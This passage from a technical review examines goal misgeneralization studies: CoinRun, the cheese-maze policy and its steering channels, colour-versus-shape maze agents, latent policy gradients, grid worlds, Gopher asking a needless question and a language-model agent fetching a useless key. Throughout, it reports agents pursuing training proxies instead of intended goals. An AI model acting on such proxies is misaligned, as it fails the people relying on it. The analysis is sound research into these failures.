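The controller given the image learned to call on the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The controller given the agent's internal representation did not learn this and mostly called on the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Similarly, when an anomaly detector used the agent's internal representation, its alarms were unrelated to whether a coin appeared in an unusual place.

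The experiment shows that the image contained enough information to find the coin, and that the controller could not recover this information from the agent's representation. That is good evidence that the information was missing from the representation or hard to extract, but it doesn't show that the information was absent from the whole network. Trinh and colleagues took the representation for their anomaly detector from the second-to-last layer, where we would expect a network to keep mainly what it needs to choose an action. If the actor doesn't use the coin, earlier layers could detect it and later ones discard it.

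They also observed that the agent's choice of action was most uncertain at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely uncertain when it met a coin in the middle of a level. They suggest that the agent may register that the coin is missing, which would require some representation of it and so count against the conclusion. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the character reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little experience of standing there with the game still running. That situation would be unfamiliar whether or not the agent could detect a coin.

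### The cheese maze

The maze agent behaved similarly. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese from the upper right corner to a random place, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right.

The team also trained networks on less predictable mazes, making 15 networks in all. Network n learned in mazes where the cheese lay on a random open square in the n-by-n block at the top right. The result for n = 5 differs from the result for n = 1 because going to the corner square is no longer enough to earn the reward. The 5-by-5 area is still a perfect correlate, since the cheese never lies outside it, but the agent also has to use the cheese as a cue to find the right square within that area.

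In the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed the n = 5 network, which they picked because they expected it to be interesting. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right. They studied only mazes with a decision square, a fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate.

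The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes with a decision square. In a second analysis, reported in a paper with the same title, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the usual 5-by-5 area. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

These rates are much more informative than the 59% in CoinRun, because the agent is far less likely to succeed by accident. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In a maze with a decision square, a mouse that goes straight from the start to the corner never touches the cheese. Apart from a few cases in which the mouse wanders into the cheese, the 71.4% must come from the mouse responding to it.

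The other 28.6% includes mazes where the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so it doesn't measure how often the mouse pursued the corner. The mouse also often stopped short of the corner itself. Turner and colleagues say they at first dismissed such cases as exceptions and later decided this was a mistake. They now think the agent's goals are richer than a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top right".

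### When the mouse chooses the cheese

Turner and colleagues used the layout of the maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to the mouse's behaviour in 8,000 mazes and checked it on 2,000 others. With four features, its predictions were correct in 83.3% of the mazes with a decision square. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been correct in 69.1%.

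| Feature of the maze | Weight | Effect of a larger distance |
|---|---|---|
| straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner | −2.786 | less likely to reach the cheese |
| path from the decision square to the cheese | −1.084 | less likely |
| straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.623 | less likely |
| straight-line distance from the decision square to the top right corner | +1.326 | more likely |

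The strongest factor was how close the cheese was to the top right. In one maze, the mouse made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not make a detour of two squares for cheese further away from the corner. The cheese seems to attract the mouse mainly in places that resemble where the cheese was in training. An agent that had learned the intended goal would go to the cheese wherever it was, because only reaching the cheese is rewarded.

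The effect of straight-line distance is also hard to explain as planning, because a straight line to the cheese may pass through walls that the mouse has to go around. Even with path length held constant, the mouse was less likely to choose cheese that was further away in a straight line. The paper reports that this result is mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese areas.

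The individual weights may be unreliable because the four distances depend on one another. Turner and colleagues had also expected the last weight in the table to be negative and could not explain why it was positive. Using three features, excluding that one, the paper predicts the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, against a baseline of 71.4%. Both analyses suggest that the choice depends on the situation and is not random. No model of the layout could predict every outcome, however, because the policy samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned.

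### Evidence from inside the maze network

About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked at the channels while moving the cheese and found eleven whose positive values followed it around the maze.

Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels influence the mouse's choice by replacing their values with values from a different maze. If the channels pass on only the cheese's location, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese had been in a different place, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. The 11% means that the channels also carry some other information.

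The effect looks much smaller when averaged over all the squares of a maze. In the post, the same kind of replacement changed action probabilities by 1.26% on average for cheese in a different place and by 0.88% for cheese in the same place, a weaker contrast than Turner expected. Most squares offer only one sensible way forward, which is probably why changing where the cheese seems to be makes little difference there. The effect appears at the forks, where conflict trials are also decided.

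Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one of the eleven channels, to +5.5. This often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese, though it worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. They measured the effect by averaging the probabilities of the steps along the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese that they had not found.

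In a further experiment, Turner and colleagues recorded the layer's values at the starting square with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's values at every step. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the mouse's probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. A difference recorded in one maze often worked in another if the cheese was in the same place, but usually not if it was elsewhere. This suggests that the subtraction hides cheese at a particular location rather than weakening a general tendency to seek cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, perhaps because the network already detects the cheese well enough.

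One reader of the post objected that a channel that follows the cheese may only encode where the cheese is, and so should not count as part of the agent's motivation to seek it. Turner replied that he uses "motivation" for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards the cheese, which includes the location signal. Under either definition, the mouse has usually detected the cheese even when it leaves it and heads for the corner. In terms of the four test conditions, the mouse uses the goal cue but sometimes gives more weight to the usual place, whereas the CoinRun agent seems hardly to use the goal cue at all. The two networks are not directly comparable, though, because the maze evidence comes from a middle layer and Trinh and colleagues' evidence probably comes from a late one.

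Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied one of the same family of maze networks. In the layer they examined, some channels responded to the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese. They suggest that the network may ignore the cheese because its position in training was so predictable, or that information about it only becomes visible in deeper layers. The second explanation fits better with the eleven channels.

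They also tried a few hand-made mazes. With no cheese, the mouse still moved up with a probability above 80%. To check whether it just preferred moving up, they built a maze in which going left led closer to the top right corner, and it went left with a probability of 96%. When they started the mouse in the top right corner and put the cheese at the bottom left, it moved towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. This is weak evidence because it comes from single mazes, but it agrees with the statistical result that cheese far from the top right has little effect on where the mouse goes.

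## Colour against shape in maze agents

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the feature that predicted the goal was a place, but it can also be a property of the goal object. If the object always has the same colour and shape in training, the agent can recognise it by either one, and training doesn't determine which it learns to use. Researchers study this choice by putting the object at a random place in each maze, so that its position no longer predicts the goal.

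### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and trained an agent to reach it. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem, which matched the old goal in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched it in shape. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise usually went to the gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (95% interval about 82% to 94%), excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach it. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Whether such a choice is an error depends on whether the designer meant the goal to be a colour or a shape.

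The 89% probably overstates the preference for colour. The paper mentions no matching exclusion for mazes in which the gem lay on the only route to the line. In those mazes, an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first, which could have counted as choosing the gem.

The line was also invisible to the agent in about half of the levels, compared with 20% for the gem. If an agent with no preference took the only object it could see, and chose between them with equal probability when it saw both or neither, it would take the gem in 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 65% of trials. Poor visibility therefore accounts for only part of the margin, if those rates also apply to the 102 trials.

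Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the levels and found that even when the objects were visible, they covered only one to four pixels, which gives hardly any information about shape. The original red line also had a few yellow pixels, and the gem's yellow differed slightly from the line's.

### Measuring preference separately from capability

The redesigned maze, a five-by-five grid with no dead ends and with matching objects, removed these defects. It also cut the computing time for one training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes, which made it possible to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

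Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded each agent's average number of moves and its preference, meaning the share of test runs in which it picked up one object before the other. The first agent they trained reached the yellow gem first in 81% of runs, which is a full preference after allowing for accidental contacts. It averaged four moves, so it had lost none of its skill.

Plotting how often an agent picks each object against how many steps it takes separates agents that would look the same on a single score. An agent that picks each object half of the time in four steps is competent and has no preference, while one that does so in 96 steps is wandering at random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek were most concerned with agents that were equally capable but preferred different objects.

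The random seed can change capability as well. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach squares specified in their input on an 8-by-8 grid. Their success rates at test ranged from about 26% to 67% across seeds, although they had performed similarly in training. Without a separate measure of capability, researchers could easily mistake such differences for differences in what the agents prefer.

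### Detection through a single colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents, differing only in random seed, to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but were as capable as the others. With a green line instead of the red one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, all agents preferred the gem, and some became less capable.

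If the agents had simply learned "go to yellow", the colour of the other object should not have mattered. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how the agent receives the picture. A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel. Yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. A yellow line therefore appears in two channels, and an agent can find it by using either one. On a black background the objects look like this:

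| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible | invisible |
| yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

An agent that learned to use the green channel can't detect a red line, and one that learned to use the red channel can't detect a green line, so in both cases the agent goes to the gem. Neither agent can detect a blue line. In these cases the agent doesn't weigh colour against shape, because it detects only one of the two objects.

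The textures could explain why the red and green lines gave such different results. The colours in the textures are unevenly spread over the three channels, which may make one channel more useful than another for finding the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more similar. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, though more agents lost capability.

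Ramanauskas and Şimşek then let the agents trained on black backgrounds choose between a red line and a green line. About equal numbers preferred each line, and many agents had no strong preference, as expected if some used the red channel, some the green and some both. These preferences also helped predict the agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). They had expected a stronger relationship.

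### What the channel explanation leaves open

In the green channel, the green line looks exactly like the training goal, and the yellow gem is equally bright but has a different shape. An agent that responded only to brightness in that channel would choose the two equally often. Many agents preferred the line, so they must have responded to its shape within the channel or avoided the red in the gem. The channel seems to determine which objects an agent can detect, but something else must determine which detected object it chooses.

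One result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so that only the red channel showed the goal. They expected no misgeneralization with only one channel to learn from. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. The green in the yellow line, which never accompanied the goal in training, may have led some agents to avoid it, but the researchers did not test this.

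Some agents also seem to have learned about both features. Agent-8894, named for its seed and trained on the yellow line, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned the line's shape and, less strongly, a preference for green.

### Retraining with another seed

All these differences arose between agents trained identically except for the random seed. Two fully capable agents could end up with opposite preferences, one for the green line and the other for the yellow gem.

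Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. The two findings are compatible, because most of the agents that chose the gem over a red line would have looked alike in the original test and differed only when the line was green. Agreement between seeds in one conflict test is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned the same rule.

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairings of objects, with 1,000 levels per pairing. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single channel, and strongly preferred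 purple lines.

The "1 in 500" figure is only a rough estimate of how common such outliers are, because one case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched for unusual agents after collecting the results, using clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting. With so many measurements for each agent, some agents were bound to be unique in some respect. However, the behaviour of Agent-439 is well established, because chance is unlikely to explain a result across 1,000 levels.

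### Agents trained on twelve coloured shapes

Brown and Young (2026) varied the training goal instead of the seed. Their twelve goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Each maze was eight squares on a side, each square was a wall with probability 0.2, and the agent and its goal started in random empty squares. Some agents trained on a single goal and others on two goals in succession. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal.

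The 298 trained agents then faced 276 two-object tests, one for each pair of the 24 objects made from four colours and six shapes. The colour green and the circle and hollow diamond shapes appeared only in these tests. Each test ended with the agent at one object, the other or neither.

Brown and Young first asked whether each agent's choices were coherent. They gave every object an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players. The difference between two scores predicts how often an agent will choose one object over the other, and the outcome of reaching neither object has a score of zero. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's tests and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, so most choices fitted a single ranking of the objects.

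Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape, probably because the maze walls were also black. Most agents pursued fewer than half of the 24 objects, though those trained on a wider variety of features pursued more.

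### What a first goal does to a second

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted into the second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal ended with much higher scores than in agents that had never trained on them.

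Training on a first goal could also interfere with what the agent learned from the second. If the agent had first trained on a red object of another shape, training on a red cross mainly strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of two goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

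### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young introduced latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from a description of the training alone. The method replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Each object has a list of features φ, which contains a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The ten numbers form a list w. The value of an object to the agent is

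v = φ · S w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table of numbers. Its diagonal entries set how readily each feature gains value in training, and the others allow training on one feature to change the value of another. When the agent meets objects a and b, the model gives the probability that it will choose a as

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

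The 1 stands for reaching neither object, an outcome with a value of zero. With only one object, the formula becomes the logistic function P = exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the value v increases.

The simulated training adjusts w step by step to increase

J = P + τ h(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the training goal. The term h(P) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when P is one half. It stops the agent from becoming completely certain, and τ sets how strongly it does so. Without a distractor, each step changes w in proportion to

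(1 − τv) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The first two factors are single numbers, so w always moves along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ.

All the lists w that give the goal this value form a hyperplane, which is a straight line when w has two entries and a flat plane when it has three. The direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so training takes w there by the shortest route. Mathematicians call this a projection, and the result is

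w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

where |Sᵀφ|² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ. A second training stage projects the new w onto the hyperplane of the second goal. This description assumes that each stage runs until w stops changing. A distractor adds a second direction of movement, so the formula doesn't hold in that case.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w to the observed choices of all 298 agents, about 82,000 test results, rather than deriving them from theory. They adjusted 57 numbers in total.

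### A worked example

Suppose an agent registers only two features, the colour red and the shape of a cross. Let S be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 for red and 2 for the cross, so shape is the more salient feature. Let τ = 0.5, so the target value 1/τ is 2, and let w start at (0, 0).

The agent first trains on a red cross, for which φ = (1, 1). Then Sᵀφ = (1, 2), whose squared entries sum to 5. The projection moves w to (2/5) × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8). The red cross now has the target value of 2, made up of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for its colour and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for its shape.

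At test the agent meets a red disc, which has only the colour, and a blue cross, which has only the shape. The formula gives

P(blue cross) = exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0.4) + 1) ≈ 4.95 / 7.44 ≈ 67%

The agent goes to the red disc 20% of the time and reaches neither object 13% of the time. Both features led to the same reward in training, but the more salient one gained four times as much value because S enters the calculation both when the agent learns and when it chooses.

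A second training stage on the red disc, with φ = (1, 0), shows why the order matters:

| Training | Final w | Value of red | Value of a cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross only | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| red disc only | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| red cross, then red disc | (2, 0.8) | 2 | 1.6 |
| red disc, then red cross | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, training on the disc raises the value of red but leaves the value of a cross unchanged, so the old preference persists. In the last row, the red cross already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training has nothing left to improve and the agent learns nothing about the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which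 also predicts blocking.

The fitted saliency matrix S shows how much the outcome depends on the particular objects. Multiplying S by Sᵀ gives a strength for each feature: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for plus signs and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. If w starts at zero, these strengths and the small interactions between features imply that shape accounts for 67% of the value of a red cross but only 44% of the value of a red diamond. This agrees with the behaviour of the two agents described earlier.

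### How well the model predicts, and its limits

Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and observed outcomes with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Their model scored 0.151. Predicting that all three outcomes were equally likely scored 0.368, and the best possible score for a model that gives each agent its own value for every object was 0.092. Their model therefore achieved nearly four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. It correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the tests that were not near-ties, or 79% when Brown and Young left out the episodes that reached neither object.

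A version that ignored the first training stage did much worse, at 0.204, so the early goals clearly mattered. A version that included both goals but ignored their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains a fairly small part of the variation. The model also predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents using only data from single-stage agents, scoring 0.185 compared with 0.378 for guessing.

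Each of the 298 agents trained with a single seed. Brown and Young argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages, such as the greater weight of shape across many agents. It is less convincing for comparisons between individual agents, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed in preference even when trained on the same goal. All 298 agents also used one network design, one training algorithm (PPO) and one kind of maze, so the fitted saliencies may not apply elsewhere.

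### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

The three experiments differ in several respects at once:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3×3 to 25×25 squares | 5×5, no dead ends | 8×8, random walls |
| Agent's picture | 64×64 pixels | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
| Width of one square | 2 to 3 pixels in the largest mazes | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
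| Training goal | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | twelve coloured shapes |
| Network | IMPALA, a residual CNN | IMPALA | CNN with three convolutional layers |
| Typical choice | colour | colour against a red line, divided against a green one | shape, with exceptions |

Image size probably contributed to the original result, since an agent can't prefer a shape it can't see. It doesn't explain the difference between the two later studies, where the objects were of similar size and clearly visible.

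The choice of shapes is the best-supported explanation, because it changed the result within a single study. Brown and Young would have concluded that colour wins if they had tested only the red diamond, and that shape wins if they had tested only the red cross. A thin diagonal line may be less salient than a cross, but neither study tested both.

The colours might matter too. In the maze with the yellow line, the gem had the same colour as the training goal, so it stayed visible in both of the goal's channels, while the red line stayed visible in only one. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel. On a black floor, changing an object's colour would make it disappear from the channel the agent had learned to use, which should make colour more important. But their walls were black, so the floor must have had some other colour. If it was white, a red object would appear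 dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object dark in the red and green ones. The agent could then see both in the green channel and recognise them by shape. This explanation is conjecture, though it would fit both sets of results. Repeating the twelve-object experiment on a black floor would test it.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the tendencies of CNNs, and cite two studies of image classification. The evidence from that field is mixed. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a network matched new objects by shape instead of colour in 68% of cases, but it had already trained on ImageNet. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), a simple CNN needed fewer examples to learn to group objects by colour than by shape.

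*What shapes feature representations?* (2020), the closest parallel to the maze agents, trained classifiers on images whose colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The classifiers favoured colour, which was also easier to read out of the network before training. The maze agents also started with random parameters and trained on goals whose colour and shape were equally good predictors. A general CNN preference for shape is therefore a weak explanation of Brown and Young's result. The difference between their network and IMPALA might still matter, but nobody has trained both in the same maze.

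## Grid-world and language-model agents that are told their goal

The maze agents had to work out from the reward alone whether they were looking for a colour or a shape. Other agents get information about the goal while they act, from an instruction, a signal or the reward they have just collected. When one of these agents strays from its goal, the test may have put the goal cue in conflict with a feature that predicted the goal in training, or it may only have added a distraction, such as an extra object that the agent could visit without breaking its instructions.

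### Goals that the input cannot specify

In the environment of Dorn and colleagues, the input could not select some of the goals. When one of those goals was the right choice, nothing in the input marked it, so an odd choice there is a result of underspecification rather than conflict. A conflict arises only if the input selects one goal and some feature of the environment draws the agent to another. If such features work like an unplanned goal input, as Dorn and colleagues suggest, then in both cases adding or removing the feature should change the agent's goal in the same way each time. Testing this is difficult because the features have to be found first.

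In a grid world designed by Shah and colleagues, the relevant feature is known. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield gives no reward but protects the agent from one monster, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples.

Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields afterwards, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and the intended rule, which is one way an agent can mix goals. The two rules did conflict at that point, because a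 shield is worthless once the monsters are gone, but these agents had hardly ever been in that situation during training.

### A remembered signal against the agent's own location

Unlike the agents in these two environments, which choose among goals without an explicit instruction for each, the agent in *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) is given a clear instruction. In the paper's Frozen T-Maze, the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, moves to the right, and chooses between a green and a purple goal at the far end. The reward is +1 for the matching goal, −1 for the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the signal.

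Once the agent has settled on its routes, it no longer needs to remember the signal. It goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and the two routes don't overlap, so it can choose the goal by its own location.

Suau and colleagues describe this in terms of the information an agent needs. If the agent moves at random, predicting its reward at the end of the maze requires both the initial signal x₀ and the current location l. Under the best policy, l is enough from the first step onwards. They prove that an agent never needs more variables in the situations its policy visits than across the whole environment, and sometimes needs fewer. A network that learns to ignore unnecessary variables can therefore come to ignore the goal without losing any reward. They call this policy confounding, because the policy creates the correlation between l and x₀.

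In CoinRun, the experimenters fixed the mismatch rate by placing the coin. Here the rate changes as the agent learns. An untrained agent wanders, so its location is a poor guide to the signal, but the mismatch rate falls towards zero as the agent settles on its routes. The remaining rate depends on how much the agent still explores. If random moves put it on the wrong route in 1% of episodes, a rule based on location would lose an average of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 reward per episode, because choosing the wrong goal instead of the right one lowers the reward by 2.

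Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, then separated the two cues by testing the agents in a maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which made them slip from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. The average return over 10 trials dropped, and the researchers conclude that the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

After the slip, the cues conflict because the signal still indicates the green goal while the location indicates the purple one. The agent did use the signal, which determined its first move, but it learned "green" as the name of a route, much as an agent following the side rule treats "red" as the name of a place. The average return is an imprecise measure of this failure because it also falls if the ice makes the agent take extra steps. The share of episodes that ended at each goal would show how often the agents followed the location instead of the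 signal, and whether they chose the wrong goal systematically or were guessing.

A second grid-world test, in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), comes closer to setting the instructed colour against a familiar cue. The agent is told which of three randomly placed coloured balls to pick up. A red box is beside the correct ball, beside a wrong ball, or absent. The test compares a neural network with a policy made of decision trees, using SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output.

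In the tree policy, the right ball made the largest positive contribution to the score for picking it up, followed by the instruction. In the neural network, the instruction lowered that score, which depended heavily on the squares around the ball. The paper concludes that the network relies on spurious correlations. Placing the box beside a wrong ball creates a conflict if the agent has learned to expect the box next to its target. But contributions to a score don't show which ball the agent picked up, and an agent needs some information about nearby squares to reach any ball. Counting how often the agent picked up each ball in each placement would be stronger evidence.

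### A partner that visits the targets in the wrong order

DeepMind's agent that follows a partner between coloured spheres is not told the right order in which to visit them. It can learn the order by watching the partner or by trying spheres and observing its past reward. The agent came from an earlier project on cultural transmission, meaning learning by watching others. In the discussion thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one of the researchers reported that the agent's failure had appeared without any effort to elicit it.

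The training helps to explain why the agent relied on its partner. The partner disappeared at random during some episodes, and the agent learned to remember the order after the partner had gone. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, not for following the partner. However, a second objective trained the network to predict the partner's relative position, which encouraged it to track the partner.

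In the test where the agent followed a partner that was always wrong, Shah and colleagues kept the partner from disappearing. They also paired the agent with a partner that moved at random. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres.

The agent faces no conflict at the first sphere, because it makes sense to follow a partner that has always been right. The conflict begins with the first penalty, when the observed reward gives the agent a reason to stop following the partner, but the partner's movement is a cue to continue. Shah and colleagues likewise say that an ideal agent would follow the partner at first, notice the penalty, and then explore to find the right order.

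This makes it a true conflict, but the goal cue is harder to use than an instruction, because a penalty shows only that the last sphere was wrong and the agent has to work out the rest. In training, the agent also rarely received a penalty while following a partner, since the partner was never wrong. A reader in the same thread objected that the environment had changed suddenly and the agent could not adapt, so it was bound to fail. This is partly fair, because the agent's network did not learn during the test. However, the agent also had training episodes without a partner, in which past reward was probably its main source of information about the order. If it had learned to use the reward there, it failed to apply that skill when a partner was present. The scores with a wrong partner don't show whether it had learned this, but testing it without a partner would show how well it can explore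 on its own.

### A needless question

Shah and colleagues found a conflict that needed no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind introduced in 2021, a prompt describing a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. According to the prompt, the system can handle "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the value of any unknown, and gives the answer once it has all the values. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns, so the system asked two questions each time. These examples play the role of training data, though Gopher's parameters did not change.

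The examples fit several rules. Each rule predicts a different number of questions when the number of unknowns changes:

| Unknowns in the expression | Ask for each unknown (intended) | Always ask two questions | Ask for each unknown, but at least once | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last column gives Gopher's typical behaviour. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it answered 8. For 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8. Shah and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. They conclude that Gopher's goal was to query the user at least once before answering. It did not simply ask two questions every time, so it had learned a good deal from the examples.

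This is the most direct conflict of the five language-model and partner-following tests, because the stated rule covers the case of no unknowns and the examples never show that case. Gopher gave the answer after its needless question, so an inability to add 6 and 2 doesn't explain the delay. The test doesn't show how much weight the written rule had, because Gopher might have behaved the same way without it. That would mean the rule had no effect, rather than a weaker effect than the examples. Running the examples without the rule, and the rule without the examples, would separate these possibilities.

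The reader who objected to the partner example also argued that it is awkward to speak of a language model's goals and that the needless question is faulty pattern-matching. Describing the model as having a goal is useful here mainly because it predicts all four rows of the table. One of the researchers conceded in the thread that language models can behave so oddly in unusual circumstances that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them. Gopher is also an old model, so the result is evidence of how a few examples can mislead a model, but not of how often current models make this mistake.

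### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested for a correlate that the researchers suspected was already there, unlike the one the Gopher experimenters created with ten examples. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, a text map of a grid world and asked it for one move at a time. The prompt told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. In maps where it needed a key to open a locked door on the way, the agent succeeded in all 100 episodes. The researchers then created two kinds of map in which the key was useless.

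The first test had a key but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of episodes. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% were towards the key. The second test had two equally short paths to the goal, with a key on one. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of episodes.

| Result | One path, key and no door | Two paths, with key | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the key | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |
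| Reached the goal | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves on a shortest path | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |

When both paths are equally short, taking the one with the key breaks no instruction, so the key is only a distraction that can influence the choice. An agent with no preference would take each path about half of the time. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval for 67.3% is about 58% to 76%, so the preference seems real, provided that the agent would have split its choices evenly without the key. The researchers found substantial differences between the paths taken in matched maps with and without the key, but they don't report how often the agent took the same path when the key was absent. Another experiment in the study gives some support for an even split, because reflecting, rotating or transposing other maps made no significant difference to the agent's performance.

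Success fell from 75.5% without the key to 71.4% with it, which the paper attributes to the agent's attraction to the key, but with about 100 episodes in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap this size. The share of moves on a shortest path was slightly higher with the key than without it. The evidence that the key changes the agent's route is much stronger than the evidence that it harms the agent's performance.

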